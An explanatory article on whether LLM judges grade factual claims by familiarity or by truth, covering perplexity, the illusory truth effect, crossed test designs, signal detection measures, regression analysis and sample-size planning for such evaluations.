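# Whether LLM judges grade factual validity by familiarity or by understanding, and how to test it

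## What it means for a model to grade by familiarity

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that grades a text, usually one written by another language model. Developers and researchers use LLM judges because models now produce far more text than people can read. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes three uses: measuring a model's performance, improving a model through rewards or feedback during training, and labelling or generating data. A judge may grade one text at a time, compare two, or rank a list. It returns a score, a ranking or a verdict such as "correct", sometimes with an explanation.

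This section is about grading factual validity, meaning whether an answer is right or a claim is true, rather than style or helpfulness. A language model learns by predicting the next word in its training text, so any text it later receives is more or less predictable given that training. A judge could give high marks to claims that resemble its training text and low marks to claims that don't. Because many true claims do resemble that text, such a judge might do well on ordinary tests while its marks hardly depend on whether a claim is true.

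### What the judge has to go on

One question in RAGTruth, a corpus of answers with errors marked by human annotators, asks for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The system under evaluation retrieved three passages and replied that the cost couldn't be determined from them. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) showed a judge this reply without the passages and asked, in three separate runs, whether it contained an error. The judge found none. When they added the passages, the same judge flagged the reply and pointed to one that gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot, possibly rising to $500.

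The reply is fluent and cautious, as a good answer would be if the information really were missing. Without the passages, the judge had only its parametric knowledge (what a model can state from training alone) and the way the reply was written. That knowledge could not have settled this case, because the error was about what three particular passages contained. The same pattern appears on a benchmark of claims paired with source texts, where Kumar and colleagues measured balanced accuracy. This is the average of the share of faulty items a judge catches and the share of sound items it doesn't flag, so guessing gives 0.5. Three judges of very different price scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it.

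In reference-free grading, the judge isn't given the correct answer. For example, the reference-free prompt in *VerifyBench* (2025), a benchmark for systems that supply rewards in training, contains a mathematics problem and a proposed solution, and asks for an analysis ending in "Yes" or "No". In reference-based grading, the judge also receives a correct answer to compare with. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) writes this procedure as v = LLM(q, r, c), where the verdict v depends on the question q, the reference answer r and the candidate answer c.

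LLM judges tend to be lenient when they have no reference answer, as Kranti and Vajjala (2026) state in their title, *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) similarly reports that ratings across 12 judge models and 5,000 prompts clustered near the top of the scale, apparently because most responses look strong in isolation. *No Free Labels* (2025) found that judges without a correct reference agreed well with experts only on questions that the judges could answer themselves.

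Giving a judge a reference helps, but matching the reference is not the same as being true. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) collected 26 answers that a dataset's reference-based labels marked wrong but human annotators judged correct after checking the facts. Judges with only the references gave these answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1, while judges with retrieved facts gave them 0.65 to 0.78. The reference lists were missing correct answers, and judges that relied on the lists scored those answers low. A test of whether a judge responds to truth therefore needs labels based on the facts, and it is cleanest when the judge has no reference to copy.

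### Token probability and perplexity

Testing for familiarity requires a way to measure it, and the usual measure is based on the probabilities a language model assigns to text. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far. After "The capital of France is", it assigns a high probability to "Paris" and a much lower one to "Lyon".

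Perplexity combines the probabilities of all the tokens in a text into a single number. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, give the standard definition for a text **u** of N tokens:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(\mathbf{u}) = \exp\left( -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(u_i \mid u_{<i}) \right)$$

Here P(u_i | u_{<i}) is the probability the model gave to token i, given everything before it. Suppose a text has four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Their negative natural logarithms are about 0.69, 0.69, 1.39 and 1.39, which average 1.04. The perplexity is the exponential of that average, about 2.83, so the model was on average about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens at each step. If every token had probability 0.5, the perplexity would be exactly 2. A low perplexity means the text was predictable to the model. Averaging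 over the N tokens makes texts of different lengths roughly comparable.

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a particular model. Using it to estimate how close the text is to the model's training data assumes that the two are related, which outsiders can seldom check because most companies keep their training data private. Haller and colleagues checked this on OLMo, a family of models with a public training corpus, and found that a statement's perplexity tracked how often its short word sequences occurred in the corpus.

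That is good support for the measure, but it doesn't show why a given text scores high. Odd word order, a rare surname, and a startling claim, in plain words, about famous people all raise perplexity.

### Familiar wording, familiar claims, familiar names

Those causes correspond to three things a judge might find familiar: the wording of a text, the claim it makes, and the people or things it names. In everyday text, when one of these is familiar, the others usually are too, so it is easy to measure one and draw conclusions about another. Researchers can separate them by editing the text.

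Haller and colleagues altered the wording of true and false statements while keeping their claims the same. They added typing errors, translated the statements into French and Spanish, or used the inverted word order of Yoda, the *Star Wars* character. For example, "The capital of France, Paris is" makes a claim that appears very often in a model's training text, but almost never in that word order.

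A claim can also be new even when every name in it is famous. Lee and colleagues replaced the answers in question-answering datasets with different ones. For one question, about the best goalkeeper, the original answer is the Italian footballer Gianluigi Buffon. If Elizabeth II replaces him, the sentence still reads smoothly and its subject is one of the best-known people of the last century, but hardly anyone has ever made that claim.

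The familiarity of a name can also vary separately from the familiarity of the claim. In one version of the same item, the new answer is Elizabeth II, who is among the fifty people in one dataset with the most Wikipedia page views. In another version it is Izumi Iimura, who is among the fifty with the fewest. Both altered claims are false and practically unheard of, and the rest of the wording can stay the same, so a judge that treats them differently is responding to the name.

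An experiment that varies only the wording can therefore show that a judge doesn't rely on one kind of familiarity, but it doesn't test for the other two. A claim can also be familiar partly because people keep denying it. Text about the idea that vitamin C prevents the common cold, for example, includes both assertions and corrections. Familiarity and parametric knowledge can lead to different verdicts on such a claim, because a model that responds only to how often the claim occurred in training will accept it, while a model that has learned the corrections can reject it.

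### Why familiarity is partial evidence, and where it fails

Grading by familiarity is a reasonable strategy. A factual question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so writers who get it right repeat each other, while the errors vary. Textbooks and encyclopaedias add more copies of what their editors have checked. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, make the same point about human readers, who learn to treat ease of reading as a marker of truth because the two often go together.

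A judge can score well on an ordinary test by grading on familiarity alone. Suppose a test contains 500 true claims, 400 of them familiar, and 500 false claims, 100 of them familiar. A judge that accepts every familiar claim and rejects every unfamiliar one grades 400 of the true claims and 400 of the false ones correctly, for an accuracy of 80%. If half of the true claims and half of the false ones were familiar, the same judge would score 50%. To rule out grading by familiarity alone, a test therefore needs a crossed design, with equal numbers of familiar true, unfamiliar true, familiar false and unfamiliar false claims.

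Familiarity is an unreliable guide to truth for some identifiable kinds of claim, most clearly new findings. A result published after a judge's training cutoff, the date its training data ends, may be true yet resemble nothing in that data. Facts that change, such as who holds an office or a record, cause a similar problem, because a judge that relies on familiarity will mark down the current answer and prefer the outdated one. This bias would be awkward in science, since novelty is a large part of what readers want from a paper.

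A judge that grades by familiarity makes the opposite mistake with popular errors. It accepts the false claim because that claim is familiar, while the correction may be comparatively rare. Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans built the TruthfulQA benchmark around such cases, with questions that invite common misconceptions and superstitions.

Fluent fabrications matter most for judges that grade other models. A language model writes by selecting probable tokens, so its errors usually have probable wording. A person who invents a statistic may give it away through clumsy phrasing or a misused term, but a model's false answers come from the same process as its true ones and read much the same. Fluency is therefore weak evidence that an answer is true. In the reply about the second floor, for example, nothing in the style suggested that the passages contradicted it.

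### The same effect in people

Psychologists have studied a related problem, the illusory truth effect, for almost fifty years. It is the tendency to judge repeated statements truer than new ones. In *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) asked participants to rate 60 plausible but obscure statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. Some statements recurred across sessions, and their ratings rose whether they were true or false.

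Later work has mostly confirmed the effect, with slightly smaller estimates of its size. Dechêne and colleagues pooled 51 studies in 2010 and found that repeated statements were rated truer than new ones by about half a standard deviation (d = 0.53), or by 0.39 when they compared ratings of the same statement before and after repetition. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They found signs that small studies with weak or negative results were missing from the literature, and after correcting for this they estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations.

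Fazio and colleagues, in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015), found the illusory truth effect even for statements that contradicted what participants demonstrably knew, and called this "knowledge neglect". But Ye and colleagues note that repetition does not consistently make extremely implausible statements more believable, and psychologists still dispute whether ease of reading overrides knowledge or only influences judgments when people lack it.

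The leading explanation for why people believe repeated statements more is that repetition makes a statement easier to process, and people mistake that ease for truth. A newer account holds that repetition strengthens the links in memory between the concepts a statement mentions. The first explanation is closer to familiarity of wording and the second to familiarity of the claim, so the distinction matters for people too. None of this shows that language models behave the same way. A token probability is not a feeling of ease, and only experiments on models can show whether repetition shifts their verdicts. But a model judge, like a person, might follow repetition even when it has the right answer available.

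### A definition of understanding that a test can use

Hasher and her colleagues could learn something about repetition because they controlled it: they decided which statements came back. With a judge, most of the exposure took place during training, out of the tester's hands, so the tester has to find or construct claims that differ in one respect and match in the other. That suggests a working definition. A judge understands a class of claims, for the purposes of grading, to the extent that its verdicts meet two conditions:

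- Among equally familiar claims, the verdicts follow truth: the judge accepts the true ones and rejects the false ones.
- Among claims with the same truth value, the verdicts do not move with familiarity.

Ignorance can look like a failure of the second condition, because any judge, including a human expert, will be less accurate about matters it has rarely met. A judge that merely lacks information accepts fewer of the unfamiliar truths and more of the unfamiliar falsehoods, so its acceptance rates for the two move closer together. A judge that grades by familiarity accepts fewer of both. A tester who looks only at overall accuracy will confuse these two judges, which need different remedies. The first needs a source to consult, while the second may need both a source and a reason to follow it.

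A judge's consistency doesn't show that it meets either condition. Chehbouni and colleagues borrow a distinction from the social sciences between reliability, which random error reduces, and validity, which systematic error reduces. They also cite evidence that judges conflate separate criteria, such as fluency and relevance. A judge that accepted every familiar claim would be perfectly reliable, because it would give the same verdict each time. Averaging over repeated runs wouldn't help, because, as Feng and colleagues point out, it reduces random error but not systematic error.

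The definition is deliberately minimal. A judge could meet it by drawing on a large and accurate store of facts, or by working out from other things it has learned whether a claim can be true, and its verdicts alone would not show which it did. Philosophers may call only the second method understanding, or neither. The difference starts to matter to someone deciding whether to trust a judge's grades when the claims go beyond what stored facts could cover.

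## Designing a test that separates familiarity from truth

A judge can reach a correct verdict in at least four ways. It may recognize the wording of the claim. It may have learned the fact in training and recall it however the claim is phrased. It may reason from evidence in the prompt or from other things it has learned. Or, lacking anything better, it may rely on the sensible prior that familiar claims are usually true. Any of these would lead a judge to accept that Paris is the capital of France, but they lead to different verdicts on rarer facts and popular errors, so a tester needs claims of those two kinds.

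| Explanation | Familiar true | Unfamiliar true | Familiar false | Unfamiliar false | After adding a source that settles the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar wording | accept | reject | accept | reject | familiar claims still win easier acceptance |
| Remembered fact | accept | guess | reject | guess | little change |
| Reasoning from evidence | accept | accept | reject | reject | remaining errors shrink |
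| Sensible prior | accept | reject | accept | reject | the effect of familiarity disappears |

"Guess" means the judge accepts unfamiliar truths and unfamiliar falsehoods at the same rate, whatever that rate is. The row for remembered facts assumes the judge has learned the corrections to popular errors, and the row for reasoning assumes it has enough evidence to reason from.

Familiar wording and a sensible prior predict the same verdict on each of the four kinds of claim, so a test that presents only the claims can't separate the two explanations. A second run can separate them by also giving the judge a passage that settles each question. A judge relying on a prior should defer to the passage. If it still accepts familiar claims more readily, it is responding to familiarity even when it has better evidence. (Swapping in a deliberately wrong reference answer instead tests whether the judge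 follows what it is given.) Haller and colleagues favour the wording explanation because they found that models' internal representations of truth degrade under superficial rewording. But the same judge may well recall facts about capital cities and guess from base rates about medieval bishops, so a test should measure how much each explanation contributes.

### Why ordinary accuracy cannot decide

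An ordinary test can reward grading by familiarity alone, as the earlier example of 1,000 claims showed. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) points out that natural text also confounds truth with style and topic. Suppose an ordinary test has 400 claims, of which 160 are familiar and true, 40 unfamiliar and true, 40 familiar and false, and 160 unfamiliar and false. A judge whose grades depend only on familiarity accepts 90% of familiar claims and 10% of unfamiliar ones. The table compares its score on this test with its score on a crossed set, which has 100 claims of each kind.

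| Kind of claim | Ordinary set | Graded correctly | Crossed set | Graded correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar true | 160 | 144 | 100 | 90 |
| Unfamiliar true | 40 | 4 | 100 | 10 |
| Familiar false | 40 | 4 | 100 | 10 |
| Unfamiliar false | 160 | 144 | 100 | 90 |
| Total | 400 | 296 (74%) | 400 | 200 (50%) |

A second judge that is right 74% of the time on every kind of claim also scores 74% on the ordinary set, and it scores the same on the crossed set. Accuracy on the ordinary set can't distinguish the two judges, although only the second has any grasp of truth.

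Correcting for chance agreement doesn't solve the problem. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a widely used set of human preferences between answers. Raw agreement exceeded Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance, by 34 to 41 percentage points. That is a good reason to report kappa, but the two judges above both have a kappa of 0.48 on the ordinary set. The problem comes from the choice of claims, so no statistic that pools them can fix it.

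### Measuring the two effects

A more realistic judge responds to both truth and familiarity. Suppose that on the crossed set it accepts 95% of familiar truths, 70% of unfamiliar truths, 40% of familiar falsehoods and 10% of unfamiliar falsehoods. Its accuracy is 79%, which sounds respectable and explains nothing. Two differences are more informative:

$$\text{truth effect} = \frac{0.95+0.70}{2}-\frac{0.40+0.10}{2}=0.575$$

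$$\text{familiarity effect} = \frac{0.95+0.40}{2}-\frac{0.70+0.10}{2}=0.275$$

The standard error of each estimate is about 0.04. Each rate p has variance p(1 − p)/100, and the standard error is half the square root of the sum of the four variances. So truth strongly affects this judge's verdicts, and familiarity also affects them, by somewhere between 20 and 35 percentage points.

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) applied the same arithmetic to a related problem in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*. They gave models 1,280 syllogisms, short arguments with two premises and a conclusion, and crossed logical validity with whether the conclusion was true in the real world. Their "content effect" has the same form as the familiarity effect, but measures the influence of plausibility instead. It was 0.348 for Qwen2.5-32B when the model answered directly and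 0.096 when it reasoned step by step first. For Qwen3-14B, it fell from 0.213 to 0.014. A tester should therefore run the judge in the mode in which it will be used.

Results also vary from model to model. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) measured the gap in accuracy between syllogisms where logic and belief agree and those where they conflict. The gap was 47 points for Llama 3.2 3B and less than one point for GPT-OSS-20B.

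### Discrimination and the acceptance threshold

A familiarity effect of 0.275 could mean that the judge tells truth from falsehood less well in one column than in the other. It could also mean that the judge tells them apart equally well in both, but accepts familiar claims more easily. Psychologists separate these possibilities with signal detection theory. In this model, each claim gives the judge some amount of evidence that it is true. True claims give more on average, but the two groups overlap, and the judge accepts any claim whose evidence exceeds a threshold. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The threshold's position relative to the midpoint between them is written c.

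Let H be the share of true claims the judge accepts and F the share of false claims it accepts. The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a study of when models choose to act, gives the standard formulas:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

A negative c means that the judge accepts easily. For the mixed judge, the familiar and unfamiliar claims give:

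| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar claims | 0.95 | 0.40 | 1.90 | −0.70 |
| Unfamiliar claims | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1.81 | +0.38 |

Familiarity shifts the threshold by about 1.07, with a standard error of 0.16, so that effect is well established. The estimated difference in discrimination (d′) is only 0.09, but its standard error is 0.33, so 400 claims are too few to rule out a real difference of half a standard deviation in either direction.

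Skipping this step and comparing raw gaps can mislead badly, because the gap can change with the judge's threshold even when its discrimination doesn't. With c = 0, a judge with d′ = 2 everywhere accepts 84% of true claims and 16% of false ones, a gap of 68 points. If the threshold drops to c = −1, it accepts 98% and 50%, a gap of 48 points, so it looks worse at telling truth from falsehood.

Psychologists argued for decades over whether believability changes how well people reason or only how readily they accept a conclusion. In a 1983 experiment by Evans and colleagues, people accepted 92% of both valid and invalid syllogisms when the conclusions were believable. When the conclusions were unbelievable, they accepted 46% of the valid syllogisms and 8% of the invalid ones. Most theories took such patterns to mean that people reason better about conclusions they find unbelievable. *Characterizing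 belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) reanalysed 22 studies with 993 participants and found that believability had no general effect on how well people told valid syllogisms from invalid ones. It mostly shifted their threshold for accepting a conclusion, although the pattern varied with reasoning ability.

A plausible explanation has a similar effect on LLM judges. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, gave 14 judges questions about images, each with a candidate answer, and varied only the explanation. Ordinary explanations moved c by about −0.4 on average, with no clear change in d′. The judges rejected 13 to 14 percentage points fewer wrong answers, but they also accepted more right ones, so overall accuracy fell by less than two points. In two controls, empty, generic explanations slightly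 raised the threshold and explanations from a different question raised it by 0.95, so the judges were not merely rewarding the presence of text. The experiment tested plausibility rather than familiarity, but it shows that a text can shift a judge's threshold without changing its discrimination.

A judge that accepts familiar claims more readily might apply a lower threshold to them, or it might count familiarity as evidence, adding the same amount to true and false claims. Both accounts produce the same acceptance rates, and therefore the same d′ and c, so these measures can't distinguish them. The two accounts predict different results when the judge must choose between a familiar falsehood and an unfamiliar truth. If the mixed judge only applies different thresholds, it should pick the truth about 90% of the time, because the choice doesn't involve a threshold. If it counts familiarity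 as evidence, it should pick the truth about 71% of the time. Both figures assume normally distributed evidence with equal spread and independent errors. Anyone whose judge ranks answers instead of grading them one by one should include pairs of this kind in the test.

### The same analysis as a regression

A logistic regression puts everything in one equation and makes it easy to add other variables. Let T be +½ for a true claim and −½ for a false one, and F be +½ for a familiar claim and −½ for an unfamiliar one. Then:

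$$\log\frac{P(\text{accept})}{1-P(\text{accept})} = \beta_0 + \beta_T T + \beta_F F + \beta_{TF}\,T F$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of acceptance. For the mixed judge the coefficients are:

- β₀ = 0.30, the judge's overall readiness to accept, where zero would mean no leaning either way.
- β_T = 3.20, the effect of truth averaged over familiar and unfamiliar claims. Being true multiplies the odds of acceptance by about 24.
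- β_F = 1.94, the effect of familiarity averaged over true and false claims. Being familiar multiplies the odds by about 7.
- β_TF = 0.31, with a standard error of 0.64, the difference between the truth effect for familiar claims and the truth effect for unfamiliar ones. A clearly positive value would mean that the judge discriminates better among familiar claims, as one would expect if it simply knew more about them.

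A probit regression, which uses z in place of the log odds, gives the signal-detection measures directly. The coefficient on T is the average d′ (1.85), the coefficient on F is the shift in threshold (1.07), and the interaction is the difference in d′ (0.09). Both regressions can use a continuous measure of familiarity instead of two categories. They can also include a separate term for each topic or template, which matters because pooling dissimilar items can distort the estimates, as Trippas, Kellen and colleagues stress.

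This analysis assumes that the evidence for true claims and for false claims has the same spread. Trippas, Handley and Verde (2014), in *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning*, explain how to check this. The tester collects a confidence rating with each verdict, uses the ratings to estimate the ratio of the two spreads, and replaces d′ and c with versions that allow for unequal spread. The 2018 meta-analysis found this unnecessary for people judging syllogisms, but language models may be different. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, ran 168,000 question-answering trials on three models and estimated ratios from 0.52 to 0.84, where 1 would mean equal spread. He measured evidence by the probability the model gave to its own answer, not by its verdict on someone else's claim, so the finding may not transfer to judges. Still, confidence ratings are easy to collect, and a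 tester who has them needn't assume equal spread.

Rates of exactly 0% or 100% cause a smaller problem, because they make z infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of claims, so 100 out of 100 becomes 100.5 out of 101. The corrected z depends on the number of claims, so a rate of 100% gives z = 2.58 with 100 claims and 1.98 with 20.

### Filling the hard cells

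Familiar truths are easy to find. The other kinds take work, and most weak tests are weak because someone filled these cells carelessly.

Obscure truths can come from archives, specialist registers or little-read encyclopaedia entries. A cleverer source is the text that developers filter out of training data. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) searches this discarded text for facts and links each one to its source documents. It also reports that sources often give different accounts of the same obscure fact, so a single document isn't enough to label such a claim true.

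Models do assign low probability to these facts. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined questions that models had answered wrongly with high confidence. For obscure entities, the first token of the true answer had a median rank of 42 among all tokens in Mistral-7B and 16 in Qwen-8B. A judge that graded by probability would mark such answers down.

TruthfulQA is the standard source of common misconceptions, with 817 questions according to *HalluLens* (2025). But the benchmark has been public for years, so a current judge may have been trained on its questions and their correct answers. Outdated facts, such as the name of a former office-holder, are a useful supplement and easy to check.

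One can create an unfamiliar falsehood by changing a detail in an obscure truth. But if the unfamiliar truths are produced by a different method, the judge may be able to separate the two sets without assessing their validity. For example, if only the false claims contain invented names, the judge can sort them by name. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models gave the highest probabilities to statements about real things, whether true or false, lower ones to fictional statements and the lowest to synthetic ones.

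The hardest requirement to meet is having false statements to which the model assigns the same probability as the true ones. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) built such a set in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* to improve on an earlier dataset by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell. Azaria and Mitchell had made false statements by random substitution, such as replacing the 1 in "Hydrogen has an atomic number of 1" with 34. Their dataset also contained the claim that zebras fly. A model could reject many of these statements because they were improbable.

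Servedio and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. For each true statement, collect every other value that the dataset offers for the same slot, and insert each one into the sentence.
2. Compute the perplexity of every version with the model under test.
3. Drop the fact unless the true version is among the 10% with the lowest perplexity. This keeps facts that the model probably knows.
4. Keep the false versions whose perplexity is less than 1.1 times that of the true one.
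5. Draw one of these at random, with a preference for lower perplexity.

For the last step, they rescale each perplexity to run from 0 for the lowest version to 1 for the highest, and set the chance of drawing version c in proportion to

$$s(c) = e^{-\mathrm{NormPP}(c)}$$

where NormPP is the rescaled perplexity. They then restrict the draw to the ten likeliest versions, and among those to the smallest group that holds 90% of the probability. Suppose the versions range from 15 to 115 and the true one has a perplexity of 20. The cut-off admits false versions below 22. One at 15 gets a weight of 1 and one at 21 gets 0.94, so they are almost equally likely to be drawn. The cut-off does most of the work.

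The perplexities of true and false statements were much closer together, and false statements often had the lower value. Servedio and colleagues then tested a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. On one layer of Llama 2-7b, the probe's accuracy was 0.83 on the old dataset. On the new, matched dataset, the probe scored 0.74 after training on the old statements and 0.77 after training on the new ones. So some of the original accuracy probably came from implausible falsehoods, but most of the advantage over guessing remained.

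Accuracy fell to about 0.59 on answers that the model itself had generated. That comparison is harder to interpret, because the researchers kept only questions that the model got right about half the time, where it is least certain. A probe's accuracy also doesn't show how well the model would judge when prompted. When researchers prompted for the label "True" or "False", accuracy on the old dataset was only about 0.54.

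A crossed design needs some changes to the recipe. Step 3 discards unfamiliar facts, so it fills only the familiar half. To fill the other half, a tester can reverse the rule and keep true statements with high perplexity. Step 4 has an upper limit but no lower one, which explains why the false statements often ended up more probable than the true ones. A band of 10% on either side would match them better. Servedio and colleagues noticed that some values had low perplexity whatever the subject. If those values appear often in false statements, a judge could learn to distrust them, so each value should appear equally often in true and false claims. Many commercial judges don't reveal token probabilities, so testers using them have to estimate familiarity some other way.

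### How many claims, and how many runs

With acceptance rates like those of the mixed judge, about 115 claims of each kind are enough for an 80% chance of detecting a familiarity effect of 0.10. Detecting an effect of 0.05 takes about 460 of each kind, and detecting a difference of 0.5 in d′ takes about 340. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends doing this calculation before an evaluation. If the number of questions is fixed, it recommends calculating the smallest effect the test could detect. The test isn't worth running if that effect is larger than anyone expects.

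The usual confidence intervals, two standard errors either side of the estimate, are also unreliable in small test sets. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that the problem arises below a few hundred items, and that the analysis needs to model the grouping when claims share a passage or template, because a hundred claims from five templates hold less information than a hundred unrelated ones. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) adds that the standard correction for grouped items gives standard errors that are too small when there are few groups, and that many evaluations have only two to ten. The best protection is to use many templates and create claims of all four kinds from each, so that any oddity in a template affects all four kinds equally.

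Judges are also inconsistent between runs. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges reversed 13% to 14% of their verdicts between runs at temperature 1, which makes token choice fairly random. At temperature 0, which removes deliberate randomness, they still reversed 3% and 8%. Averaging several runs per claim reduces this variation, but the claim remains the unit of analysis. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such comparisons, warns that treating repeated runs as independent observations understates the standard error.

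Running a judge more times doesn't correct its bias. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 judges mark 2,377 essays at least three times each. One or two runs were enough for a fairly stable score, but more runs didn't make the judges as accurate as a second trained human marker. In the same study, moving to a new version of a model shifted its severity by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale, so a test result applies only to the version tested. The temperature should also stay fixed, because Cacioli found that changing it altered both the threshold and the measured discrimination.

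Two judges that grade the same claims should be compared claim by claim, using a paired test such as McNemar's, which counts the claims that only one of them grades correctly. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports a median efficiency gain of 2.15 times from pairing the verdicts rather than treating the two sets as unrelated.

### Order, difficulty and labels

Some judges prefer whichever answer comes first. Norman and colleagues found two judges that gave the same verdict on repeated runs more than 95% of the time but still had a strong position bias. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B 60 pairs of equally good answers, each in both orders. For 58 pairs, it chose the same position both times. The test should therefore present each pair in both orders. The answers in a pair should also be similar in length. Usami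 and colleagues also include pairs of identical answers, where any preference is an error.

Tests of single claims have an equivalent problem, because models tend to answer "yes" more often than "no". *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance* (2025) confirmed this pattern for simple logical arguments. To control for it, a tester can ask "Is this claim true?" in half of the trials and "Is this claim false?" in the other half.

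Familiar and unfamiliar claims should also be equally hard in every other respect. Servedio and colleagues point out that an element's standard state has only three possible values, while a city could be in any of many countries. If the familiar claims are about states of matter and the unfamiliar ones are about cities, the unfamiliar claims will be harder for reasons unrelated to exposure. Matching the claims on topic, length, negation and number of possible answers removes most of this extra difficulty.

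Labelling errors can also distort the results. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) rechecked 1,749 items from fact-checking datasets and found 6.7% mislabelled and another 9.1% ambiguous, enough to change the ranking of models. In a crossed design, these errors are unlikely to be spread evenly, because obscure true claims are the hardest to check. Suppose 15% of the mixed judge's "unfamiliar true" claims are really false. Its measured acceptance rate for that group drops from 0.70 to 0.61, and its d′ for unfamiliar claims drops from 1.81 to about 1.56. The label errors alone would make the judge seem to understand unfamiliar claims less well than it does.

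Two people should check each label in the obscure cells against a source, without seeing the judge's verdict. If software converts the judge's replies into verdicts, someone should also check a sample of the conversions. Cacioli checked 1,200 automatically scored answers and found that the software had missed 30% of the matches it should have made, mostly because the list of acceptable answers was incomplete.

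### Fixing the predictions first

Before running the test, the tester should write down the pattern of results expected under each rival explanation, the smallest effect that would matter, the rules for excluding claims, the main analysis and, if there will be many comparisons, how to correct for them. A tester who has already seen the results can usually find an explanation that fits them. For example, they may decide that an obscure truth the judge rejected was ambiguous, or that a popular error it accepted was partly true.

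Three studies set predictions or criteria in advance and reported the failures. Cacioli predicted that temperature would move only the threshold, and reported that this prediction failed. Sunkavalli published two failed predictions alongside the successful ones. Usami and colleagues required a lower bound of 0.75 on how often a judge picked the better answer, and recorded a miss when one configuration reached 0.745.

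### What design errors look like in the data

Most errors leave a trace that a tester can look for before trusting the result.

| Error | Trace in the data |
|---|---|
| Familiarity still goes with truth | d′ for all claims together is well above d′ within each level of familiarity. For the truth-blind judge on the ordinary set it is 1.29 overall and zero within each level. |
| The false claims are absurd | The judge rejects nearly all of them, familiar or not, and accuracy drops once equally probable falsehoods replace them. |
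| Style gives the label away | A simple classifier that sees only length, punctuation and common words predicts the labels better than chance. |
| Unfamiliar claims are harder in themselves | They remain harder when the judge has a source that settles the question. |
| Labels in one cell are wrong | Several unrelated judges "fail" on the same few claims, and human checkers disagree about them. |
| Repeated runs count as separate claims | The standard error keeps shrinking as runs increase, with no new claims. |
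| The judge leans towards "yes" | c changes sign when the question asks whether the claim is false. |
| Familiar text gets higher marks for everything | Ratings of interest or style rise as much as ratings of truth. |

Repeated exposure makes people like things more as well as believe them more. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) notes that most studies of the illusory truth effect never checked which of the two they had measured. A few extra questions about a quality other than truth are enough to find out.

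Even in a well-designed test, an average can also hide a type of task that the judge grades poorly. In a larger run of 485 tasks, Usami and colleagues found that one judge, given a strict prompt, agreed with the benchmark's labels on about 80% of judgments and met their overall requirement, but agreed on only 38% for tasks about following precise instructions.

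## Measuring familiarity and checking whether scores follow it

To fill a crossed design, a tester has to decide how familiar each claim is to the judge. The direct way is to check the judge's training data, but most companies keep it private, so researchers use substitutes. Five are available, and they can give different results for the same claim.

| Measure | What the tester needs | What it misses |
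|---|---|---|
| Perplexity under the judge itself | Token probabilities from the judge | Why a text is improbable: wording, claim, names, length and style all affect the number |
| Perplexity under a stand-in model | Any open model | Whatever is peculiar to the judge, including its own habits of phrasing |
| Phrase counts | A judge whose training corpus is public | Paraphrases, and whether the corpus asserts or denies the claim |
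| Popularity of the names | Page views or a similar index | Whether anyone has ever made the claim |
| Asking the judge | A prompt | The difference between having met a claim and believing it |

### What each measure picks up

Perplexity is the most common measure of familiarity, but a rare word raises it less in a longer text. Suppose every token in a claim has a probability of 0.5, except one rare name with a probability of 0.001. In a claim of five tokens, the name raises the perplexity from 2 to 6.9. In an answer of fifty tokens, the same name raises it only to 2.3. A long, fluent answer can therefore contain an unfamiliar claim and still count as familiar. The model also has more context when predicting later tokens, which tends to lower the perplexity of long answers further.

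Perplexity also depends on how the model divides words into tokens. A word with a probability of 1/64 has a perplexity of 64 if it forms a single token, but only 4 if it forms three tokens with a probability of 1/4 each. This matters most when comparing languages, because models usually split words from rarer languages into more tokens.

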